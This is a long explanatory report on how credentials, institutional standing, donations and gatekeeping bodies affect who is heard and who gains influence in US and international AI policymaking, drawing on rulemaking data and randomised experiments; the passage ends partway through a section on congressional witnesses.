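# How Credentials and Institutional Approval Shape Who Influences AI Policy

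## Who decides AI policy, and what credentials and approval mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the body of laws, executive orders, technical standards and company commitments that govern how people build and use AI systems. Legislators and officials write the binding parts. Many have no technical training, so they take advice from academics, company staff, campaigners and lobbyists, but they have time to hear only some of those who offer it. A doctorate, a post at a well-known university or a seat on an official panel can help a person be heard. Researchers find it much harder to determine whether it also gives that person influence over the outcome.

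### Who holds formal power

Formal power is the legal authority to make binding decisions. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, distinguishes it from informal power, which is the ability to use research, argument or coordination to influence the people who hold that authority. Outside advisers have only informal power, however eminent they are.

Legislatures hold the broadest formal power. The US Congress makes national law and sets a federal budget of roughly $6 trillion, though its committees can stop a bill long before a vote. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI bill. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it into 11 bills. None of these had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared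 Committee this Summer* (2026).

In early December the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states writing their own. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks. Congress can override such laws. The FRONTIER Act, the safety portion of the Obernolte–Trahan package, would have barred states from adding certain obligations. But by late November Trahan was rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

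Presidents and ministers can move faster. A US president can issue an executive order within hours of a crisis, although it cannot override a statute. One order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury and the security departments 60 days to work on the safe deployment of the most capable models. Agencies carry out laws and orders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced AI chips. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models for national security risks, under agreements that National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes as voluntary. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the member governments adopt them, as they did with the AI Act of 2024.

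International bodies mostly depend on the consent of states. A treaty binds the countries that join it, and UN General Assembly resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations. States may withhold their consent. In September 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*.

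Companies decide what AI systems to build and release wherever no law stops them. A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the most capable level of the time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and they have chosen different ones. The June draft applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), while the FRONTIER Act covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. On September 29, 2026, leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for such models. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super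 Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and President Donald Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord's full title contains the words "super intelligence", which now have two meanings. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In federal documents, the term can therefore include a spam filter, because it covers the same technologies as the old one, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported.

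Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans, through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of it. Superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, is the main source of concern about this risk. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) draws on questionnaires given to twelve decision makers in North America and Europe. One of them, the scientific director of a research institute, said the main worry was that nobody yet knows how to control AI smarter than people, and that developers are racing towards it anyway. Bills usually use the term "catastrophic risk" instead, which has a far lower threshold. The June draft defined it as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a short list of causes such as cyberattacks and weapons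 of mass destruction.

### Credentials, standing and approval

The word "expert" covers at least three qualities, though discussions of who gets heard often treat them as one. A credential is a formal mark of expertise or achievement that belongs to a person, such as a doctorate, a professorship or a Nobel Prize. Institutional standing is the influence a person has because of the organisation they work for or represent, and they lose most of it when they leave. Approval comes from a gatekeeping body, an organisation that must select a person before they can enter a policy process. Examples include a ministry that appoints advisers, a parliamentary committee that picks its witnesses, and the UN General Assembly, which appoints the UN's scientific panel on AI.

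Jay Clayton's career shows that a person can win institutional approval to work on AI policy without a credential in AI. In October 2026 Trump chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Clayton had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as US attorney for the Southern District of New York, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Those posts carry a great deal of standing, and the president's choice is the highest kind of approval, but none of them is a credential in AI. Obernolte has a graduate degree in the subject, but he has a vote in Congress because a California district elected him, and that vote would count the same without the degree.

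Gatekeepers also differ in the credentials they reward. 80,000 Hours reports that 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff under President Biden had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term. Such a degree presumably helped applicants more under Biden, though the difference may also reflect who applied.

### From being heard to changing a decision

Access means being heard by people with the power to decide. Influence means causing them to make a different decision than they otherwise would have. A series of progressively stronger outcomes falls between the two, but each can happen without any influence.

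| Outcome | Typical evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | A meeting, a hearing, a seat, a submission that an official reads | Officials want to be seen to consult |
| Being cited | An official report names the work | The official wanted support for a view already held |
| Having wording adopted | A law or standard follows the proposed text | The drafters had the same idea, or took it from someone else |
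| Changing a decision | The outcome differs from what it would otherwise have been | Chance, or another cause acting at the same time |

Scholars of research use have worked with similar scales for decades. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) surveyed 1,229 social scientists at Canadian universities about what had become of their work over the previous five years. At least sometimes, 868 had passed results to the relevant practitioners; 630 had seen their work cited, and 460 believed it had influenced a choice or decision. The largest drop came at the first step, where 361 had passed nothing on. A longer publication list, the nearest thing in the survey to a credential, was associated with a better chance of being cited and, more weakly, of influencing a decision. Users' receptivity mattered at every stage up to and including influence.

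The absolute numbers are somewhat suspect because researchers were reporting on their own importance, and an answer of "sometimes" was enough to pass a rung. Few of them could have known what the practitioners would have decided without the research.

Attending a meeting or holding a seat proves only that someone has access to policymakers. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella were among the many executives at the White House meeting on the September accord, but neither signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Their attendance doesn't show whether they changed the text. A seat on the Super Intelligence Force offers more than a single meeting does, but the group's task is to send the president a report within 120 days, and he may ignore it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super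 Intelligence Force'* lists Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, among the external participants, which so far is evidence only of her access. Much less prominent people gain access too. One of the respondents to Mackenzie and colleagues ran a new think tank and had addressed a UN committee.

Studies nonetheless concentrate on access because meetings leave records, while researchers cannot observe what an official would have decided without them. ECPR, a European association of political scientists, observes in its outline of a conference panel on interest groups that access helps groups gain influence and is often easier to measure than power.

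### The selection problem

Gatekeepers do not choose people at random, so the people they choose differ from everyone else before their roles begin. This selection problem makes it hard to tell whether a role gave someone influence. Suppose a ministry appoints a professor to its AI advisory board and a year later adopts the licensing scheme that the professor has advocated for a decade. The appointment may have made the difference. But the minister may have read the professor's books long before and would have adopted the scheme anyway, or the ministry may have already settled on licensing and looked for a distinguished supporter. In either of those cases, the appointment resulted from earlier influence or agreement and did not cause the policy.

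It is also hard to tell how much lobbying changes policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump, but the administration had already rolled back broad chip controls earlier that year. Huang may have persuaded Trump, or Trump may have already been moving toward allowing the sales and simply liked Huang.

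Random assignment avoids this problem because selection doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities who were attending a convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Only 37.9% of those invited came, and younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend. Comparing mayors who attended with those who didn't would therefore have mixed the effect of the session with existing differences between the mayors. The researchers instead compared everyone invited with everyone not invited. They estimated that attending raised the chance of a municipality using the letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from a base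 of 32%.

This is strong evidence that a hearing can change policy, but the measure was cheap and few people would oppose it. The researchers also did not vary who presented the findings. Everyone heard them at a session organised by well-known universities and a trusted municipal association, so the experiment cannot show how much the organisers' reputations contributed.

When a lottery isn't possible, a before-and-after comparison may help, provided that one thing changes abruptly and the rest stays the same. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24% and stayed down for a long time. It fell further if the senator had sat on powerful committees. The lobbyists' degrees and knowledge had not changed, but they had lost a connection,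 so the fall in revenue is a fair estimate of what clients had been paying for it. The revenue figures don't show whether those clients had been getting changes in policy for their money.

### The arguments over expert gatekeeping

Supporters of expert gatekeeping argue that officials have to weigh claims about systems they cannot test themselves, and that a plausible error can end up in law. They want somebody to sort sound claims from unsound ones before they reach a minister, and they expect people with training and a professional reputation to lose to make fewer mistakes. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that reaches US regulators, points to two complications: AI capabilities advance faster than evidence about their effects, and no single body can form an expert consensus. One proposal, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), would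 give the leading role to one of the largest machine learning conferences.

Politicians can also judge evidence and advice without such a filter. In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found that officials would pay more for the results of larger studies, though their beliefs seemed to respond to sample size less than statistical theory would suggest. A senator who answered Mackenzie and colleagues depends on interest groups because he could not otherwise master so many issues. He asks each group who disagrees with it and why, and he discounts its view if he later discovers a serious objection that the group kept quiet about. This screens groups for candour, so a group with no credentials can pass.

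Critics object first to who is excluded from AI policymaking. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), a study of Ghana's national AI strategy, draws on earlier research finding that national AI policy processes often favour government, industry, academia and technical experts. Teachers, parents, rural communities and disability advocates know things about the effects of AI in a classroom that a computer scientist may not, but they have no credential for that knowledge. Consulting them late may not help, because it can simply legitimise a decision that officials have already made.

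The other worry is conflicts of interest. The people who build frontier systems hold much of the detailed knowledge about them, so selecting for technical knowledge will tend to admit people with money at stake. The danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, asks policymakers to consider why the AI developer Anthropic is calling for regulation, and argues that firms with large legal departments can absorb compliance costs that would shut start-ups out. This gives an established company a motive to ask for strict rules, but it does not show that Anthropic acted on that motive, since a company that sincerely feared its own technology would ask for many of the same things.

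## Written evidence: whose research and comments reach officials

Anyone can send a US federal agency written evidence about a proposed rule, without an invitation, a degree or an employer. It is less clear whose submissions contain evidence officials can use, or how often officials change a rule after reading them.

### How a comment reaches an agency

Congress passes broad statutes and leaves agencies to write the detailed rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the process, called notice-and-comment. An agency drafts a rule, and the White House budget office reviews the draft if the rule is significant. The agency then publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and accepts comments for at least 30 days, according to *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a guide from ATF, the federal firearms agency. Afterwards it reviews the comments, revises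 the draft, sends a significant rule back to the White House and publishes the final version.

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, entitles "interested persons" to submit written data, views or arguments. The agency must consider the relevant material and explain the basis of its final rule. It must also respond to significant comments. For decades courts treated this duty to respond as part of the test for whether a rule was arbitrary, but about ten years ago the Supreme Court described it as a procedural requirement of the Act itself, according to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*. In principle, an agency therefore runs the same legal risk whether it ignores a serious objection from an unknown student or from a Nobel laureate.

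The Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains that agencies gather information before drafting a rule through informal conversations with interested people and organisations. An agency may also publish an advance notice, which invites anyone to comment before a proposal exists. The informal conversations, however, presumably favour people whom officials already know.

The Act lets agencies skip the comment procedure for good cause and does not require it for general statements of policy. That second exception matters for AI because agencies working on it often issue a request for information and follow it with guidance or a report instead of a binding rule. Several departments, including Energy and Transportation, also announced in 2025 that they would stop sharing draft environmental reviews with the public, according to *Trump has largely deprived the US public of a voice*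 (2026), a Mother Jones article critical of the change. These reviews cover federally approved projects, including data centres.

### Who supplies the evidence on AI

Most proposed rules draw few public comments. The median is about 12 and the most common number is zero, according to a speaker at the *Forum on Enhancing Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, held by ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure. AI proposals and requests draw far more. Sarah Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington collected 40 AI dockets from 10 agencies for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Each docket is a public file that holds a proposal or request and the comments on it, and the 40 contained 13,698 comments in total.

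The researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. They then excluded supplementary attachments, files without readable text and duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared how many sources different kinds of commenters cited in comments of equal length. In the table, a value of 2 means that a group cited twice as many sources as businesses did.

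| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Citations of research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | about 8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | about 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.15 | about 5.6, with a wide margin of error |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | no clear difference |
| Business | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 | about 0.6 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms write informally and their associations make the legal arguments.

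These figures count against one version of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical literature. Companies may not need that literature to influence officials, and the researchers read the sparse citations as a sign that firms rely instead on their status and experience, that is, on institutional standing. But a company describing its own unreleased model may have no published source to cite, and its comment could still be the most useful information in the docket. Companies also meet ministers and officials directly, so their written comments are only part of what they tell governments.

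Universities have the clearest advantage in research, as expected, since they produce it. The study shows that people writing from universities supply more research, but it does not record whether the person who signed a comment had a doctorate or a professorship. It also leaves open whether an equally well-sourced comment from an unaffiliated person would fare worse.

Much of the research that commenters cite has not passed peer review. Preprints, which are papers posted online before independent scientists have vetted them for a journal or conference, made up 1,867 of the 4,451 research citations (41.9%). This share did not differ reliably between kinds of commenters. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, although the newest had had little time to do so. Governments also cite many preprints. Tran and colleagues cite Suh and Byrne, who found that preprints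 rose from 5% of research citations in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40% in 2024.

Preprints let a little-known researcher put a finding before officials without waiting a year or more for a journal's approval. But officials must then judge the work without the quality check that peer review provides. Those who cannot assess the method may rely on the author's employer or reputation instead, so those credentials would matter more as journal approval matters less. Nobody has tested this on the AI dockets.

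Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but just 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so frequent self-citation is a practice of particular organisations more than of industry. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and the researchers offer it as a lead for further study. An organisation that employs both scientists and policy staff can write a paper and then submit it as evidence, which an individual commenter can rarely do.

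The two-page minimum limits what the study can show about ordinary people. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the excluded short comments, or about 80%. A teacher's single paragraph about how pupils use a chatbot would have been excluded, even if it told the agency something new. The individuals who remained had written at length and still cited the fewest sources, so including the rest would probably widen the gap between individuals and other commenters. The sample is also narrower than the headline number suggests, since one regression table places all 2,664 comments in 26 dockets. Most importantly, the researchers measured the evidence that commenters supplied, not its effect on policy. Many of the dockets have not produced any regulation, so there was no final rule to examine for an effect.

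### Whether agencies act on what they read

Studies of other federal rules give some idea of what happens next. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Tran and colleagues report that roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text, as does Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026). Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

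Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. The duty to respond makes this plausible. An agency that rejects a trade association's argument has good reason to describe and answer it at length, because the association can afford to sue. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) reports that organised interests tend to submit massive comments that appear aimed at "packing the record" for later litigation, while individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information. A citation in a final rule may therefore reflect a commenter's ability to sue rather than the strength of the evidence.

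Agencies sometimes adopt a commenter's words. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that comment on draft rules, examined 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision in a proposed rule and its final version. According to a language model's classification, the agency adopted specific phrasing from the comment in 13.8% of cases, met the concern in its own words in 15.8%, and rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. In the other 35.0%, the comment and the provision shared a topic but there was no evidence of influence. A human checker confirmed 80% of the cases of adopted wording, though several commenters may have proposed the same phrase.

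According to *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy significantly less often. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to arguments about a rule's legal foundation but rarely changed policy because of them, which fits Love's account.

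Fan and Yao studied individual obligations in a set of environmental rules, such as deadlines and emissions limits. Agencies revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. This difference may arise because controversial rules attract both more comments and more revision. When the researchers compared obligations within the same rule, the difference shrank and could have been due to chance. Most of the revised obligations had received no comments. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality between commenters arises mainly before an agency responds, because only some have the resources to find the obligations that matter in a 200-page proposal and contest them.

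Agencies do not always defer to rank. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to their colleagues, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. This is some of the better evidence that merit can count for more than position, although every commenter in the sample held elected office. Kinnard also measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, and Love's results show that a citation can mean little.

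Research on business influence suggests the opposite. Fan and Yao cite a 2006 study by Yackee and Yackee, who found that business comments influenced final rules and other comments did not. If the same holds for AI, businesses have the most effect despite citing the least evidence, and universities gain little from their references. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued data and technical recommendations. If officials do value these, that pattern would be surprising, though businesses may supply data and recommendations without citing anything. Researchers cannot settle the question until more AI dockets end in binding rules.

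How officials read comments may also change soon. According to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*, the Conference, which organized the forum on public input, began a study in October 2026 of how agencies process comments, including the algorithmic tools they use. If software sorts thousands of submissions before a person sees any, its criteria will help determine whose comments officials read.

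### The scientists whom international organisations keep citing

Officials also look for research themselves, and here a scientist's record seems to matter a great deal. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, studied the documents of intergovernmental organisations such as the World Health Organization and the World Bank. They linked Overton, a database of policy documents, to Scopus, a database of academic papers, and identified 230,737 papers that these organisations had cited between 2015 and 2023. Only 0.71% of papers published since 2015 had received such a citation.

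The researchers then tried to predict which papers policy documents would cite. They grouped papers by journal, by how many of their references already had policy citations, and by how many policy-cited papers any of the authors had written before. For each group, they calculated the share of earlier papers that policy documents had cited and used it as the probability that a new paper would be cited. If 100 of 1,000 earlier papers in a group had policy citations, each new paper in it would get a 10% chance. They added up these probabilities to get the expected number of cited papers for each country, then compared it with the actual number.

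The predictions improved markedly when the researchers included authors' records, coming within 10% of the actual totals for 26 of the 40 most productive countries. A paper had a better than 10% chance of a policy citation, about 14 times the average, if any of its authors already had at least eight policy-cited papers. The chance also rose with a paper's references, from 0.25% for papers that cited no policy-cited work to 30% for those that cited more than eight such papers. Asatani and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, a sociologist's term for advantages that accumulate for people who already have them.

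Merit could produce the same pattern. A scientist who has written useful papers on flood risk will probably write more of them, and officials could cite each one without noticing who wrote it. Papers with policy citations also tend to have more academic citations. Reputation could also explain the pattern, since busy officials may look first for authors they recognise. Another possible cause is networks, since scientists who advise an organisation, or work with people who do, may hear early what it needs.

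The researchers tried to separate topic from status in climate modelling. They ranked scientists by their share of the field's policy-cited papers and selected from the top until the group accounted for 30% of those papers. The group had 258 people, 0.62% of the field's policy-cited scientists. The researchers then matched the group's papers with papers by other people on nearly the same subject, published within a year of each other. Across 2,450 pairs, policy documents cited 50.1% of the group's papers and 28.1% of the others.

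That gap probably overstates the effect of status. The researchers chose the influential group by policy citations, and the years they counted largely overlap with those of the matched papers. A highly cited paper could help put its author in the group and then count as evidence of the author's advantage, so some gap would appear even if officials ignored authors' names. The researchers also matched papers by the similarity of their abstracts, which is weak evidence of whether one paper had better data than the other.

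The evidence for a network is better. Of the 258 scientists, 97 had helped write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The study counts citations by the IPCC, so some of these scientists may have been citing their own work. The IPCC may also have recruited people who were already prominent, which is the selection problem again. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing officials the same paper under different authors' names. The safest conclusion from the present data is that past policy citations predict future ones, for reasons that probably include all three.

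AI had a less settled elite during the period. In the data science and AI category, it took 3.5% of the policy-cited scientists to account for 30% of the papers, more than five times the share in climate modelling, and the leading authors had no clear core of collaborators. A newcomer to AI policy so faced fewer established names than a newcomer to climate policy. According to Asatani and colleagues, a tight network can give clear advice quickly but may overlook new problems and scholars from poorer countries, while a scattered field takes longer to reach a view that officials can use.

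### A proposal for one scientific voice

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University wants AI researchers to build consensus more as climate scientists do. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, he argues that the field has many ways to produce evidence and a few to summarise it, but no process for agreeing on what it shows. He wants NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to lead that process because he thinks no other venue matches its reach among AI scientists or its reputation outside the field.

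His model is the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise while balancing region, gender and discipline. The authors argue until they agree instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that depart from the science.

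NeurIPS would start smaller, with a standing working group, a track for papers that survey or reconcile existing evidence, and debates accompanied by surveys of researchers' views. Bommasani suggests beginning with technical questions. One is which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a law to require. Another is what should bring a model under regulation, since researchers disagree about whether the computing power used in training is a good proxy for danger.

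This could make NeurIPS a new gatekeeper. Officials who treated its statements as the scientific consensus would have a reason to discount everyone else, although NeurIPS would have no legal authority and anyone could still write to an agency. Its conclusions could also gain legal force indirectly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of certain powerful models to evaluate them with protocols that reflect "the state of the art", and a NeurIPS statement could shape how regulators interpret that phrase. Bommasani stresses that the conference is broadly accessible, but attending it would not guarantee a place on the working group.

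Bommasani acknowledges that industry is entangled with NeurIPS through attendance, leadership and funding, and expects the conference to manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer can step aside from a colleague's paper, but AI companies have a stake in almost every question the working group would consider. He also warns that parallel efforts at consensus may do harm by splitting the field. If officials accepted that argument, they would see a rival group of scientists as a problem simply because it existed. NeurIPS would also not be the only body seeking scientific consensus, since the UN now has its own scientific panel.

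Many AI researchers may not want the role, either because they think a scientific conference should stay out of policy or because they disagree too deeply. Bommasani replies that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people who differ about the risks can still agree on how to measure them. A harder problem is that consensus tends to favour expected outcomes, on which scientists can agree, and play down extreme ones, as critics have argued of the IPCC. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus body could say the least about the possibility of human extinction. The IPCC's practice of publishing dissenting comments and alternative interpretations would reduce that danger if NeurIPS adopted it and officials read beyond the summary.

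## What makes lawmakers respond: expertise, stories, donors and peers

A federal agency must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, but a legislator can delete an email without reading it. Legislators and their staff decide whose material to open, whom to meet and whom to invite to a hearing. Researchers have run randomised experiments to learn what makes legislative offices open an email or arrange a meeting. To study hearing invitations, they rely on records of who testified.

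### Facts and stories in an email

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether facts or stories do more to interest legislators in AI. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar that December. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails.

Some of the emails told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral, factual information about AI, with a fact sheet. The control emails contained only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website, as Schiff and Schiff explained in a later article for the London School of Economics. The researchers also varied the issue frame, with some emails emphasising economic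 and technological competition and others emphasising ethics and social effects. They recorded whether anyone clicked through to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of control offices had engaged, expert information would have brought the share to 12.8% and stories to 13.4%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expert information, even on such a technical subject. The ethical frame worked as well as the economic one among both Republicans and Democrats. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI legislation.

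"Expert information" here means the content of the email, not the sender's qualifications. Every email came from the same think tank, so the experiment did not test whether the sender matters. A professor, a company and a volunteer might have got very different responses to the same fact sheet. The control emails also introduced the think tank, so the 28% increase does not include any attention its name attracted. Measuring that would have required sending some offices the same message from an unknown organisation. Part of the increase may also come from the links, since a story or a fact sheet is probably more tempting to click than an organisation's home page.

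The emails went out about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was a minor subject in most statehouses. A legislator who now hears from many groups about AI may pay more attention to the sender's name when deciding what to read. A click is also a very weak form of access, and the results may not apply to in-person briefings, such as those campaigners have given British parliamentarians.

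Researchers at Pennsylvania State University came a little closer to testing the effect of the sender. They ran five randomised trials, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails to legislators about substance use, according to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*. In the first two, legislators were more likely to open the fact sheet if the sender described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. Personal experience can evidently attract attention without any formal credential. But the story changed both the email's content and what legislators knew about the sender, so the trials do not separate the two effects.

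### Whether an expert's name adds anything

A clean way to test a credential is to keep the message the same and change its stated author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, with 1,601 Americans recruited online in July 2024. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it and then rated it again. The four policies concerned geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. An AI model had written every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was a human policy expert, others that it was an expert AI, and the rest nothing about the author.

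The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose about 1 point more with the human expert label than with the AI label, and the published estimates imply a similar advantage over no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although 89% of participants who saw the expert label and 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The study had enough participants to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference, so the expert label may still have had a smaller effect.

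This is evidence that readers don't simply defer to experts, but the label was a weak credential because it gave no name, university or post. The researchers had also asked the AI model to use evidence and expert endorsements, so even the unlabelled messages carried some expert authority. Most importantly, the participants were members of the public who had agreed to read the message. A legislator's staff must first decide whether to read it, and a credential may matter most then.

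Research suggests that academics have an advantage in state legislatures. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators and traced how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. They argue that sponsors kept the support of both parties partly by enlisting academics, whom both sides considered credible. Civil rights groups and technology executives, by contrast, can provoke opposition from one party. If this is right, academics were useful to sponsors partly because their position made them look neutral.

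This evidence is weaker than experimental evidence. Only 129 of the 7,355 offices contacted answered the survey, and the case studies cover only bills that became law. Academics may have endorsed just as many bills that failed. Their advantage may also be shrinking, since Jacobson and colleagues found that the parties had a harder time cooperating as AI was drawn into existing partisan disputes and lobbying became better coordinated.

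### What donors get

Campaign donations, rather than expertise, may explain some people's access to lawmakers. If a well-known executive has also donated to campaigns, a meeting that seems to be granted for their expertise may be a response to the money. Comparing donors with non-donors is subject to selection bias, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, got around this problem with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, requested meetings with 191 members of the House of Representatives about a bill to ban a chemical. All were from one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend.

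The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and randomly chose one from each set. The chosen office received an email that described the visitors as donors, and the other two received the same email with the visitors described as constituents. The table shows how often the visitors met someone of a given rank or higher.

| Who met the visitors | Described as donors (64 offices) | Described as constituents (127 offices) |
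|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| Member or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any of the above, a legislative director or a deputy chief of staff | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone from the office | 48.4% | 43.3% |

Donors were only slightly more likely than constituents to get a meeting of any kind, and chance could easily explain that difference. But donors met senior people much more often. A member or chief of staff met 8 of the 64 groups of donors and 3 of the 127 groups of constituents. Those are few meetings, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker for meetings with members of Congress alone, where that probability was 7%.

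The email did not say that the visitors had donated to that member. Offices may have hoped for future donations, but Kalla and Broockman point out that staff might also expect donors to know more about policy or care more about the bill. Some of the advantage could therefore have come from presumed expertise, which would make the effects of money and credentials harder to separate.

None of the emails mentioned a credential, so the experiment does not show whether a professor would have done better than a donor. Legislators in the two groups cosponsored the bill at the same rate during the study, but only nine did so in total, which is too few to tell whether the better meetings had any influence.

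### How Congress chooses its witnesses

Anyone can write to Congress, but only invited witnesses can testify. House committee staff identify possible witnesses and often interview them before the committee invites anyone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The chair has the final say on whom to invite, as *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, explains.

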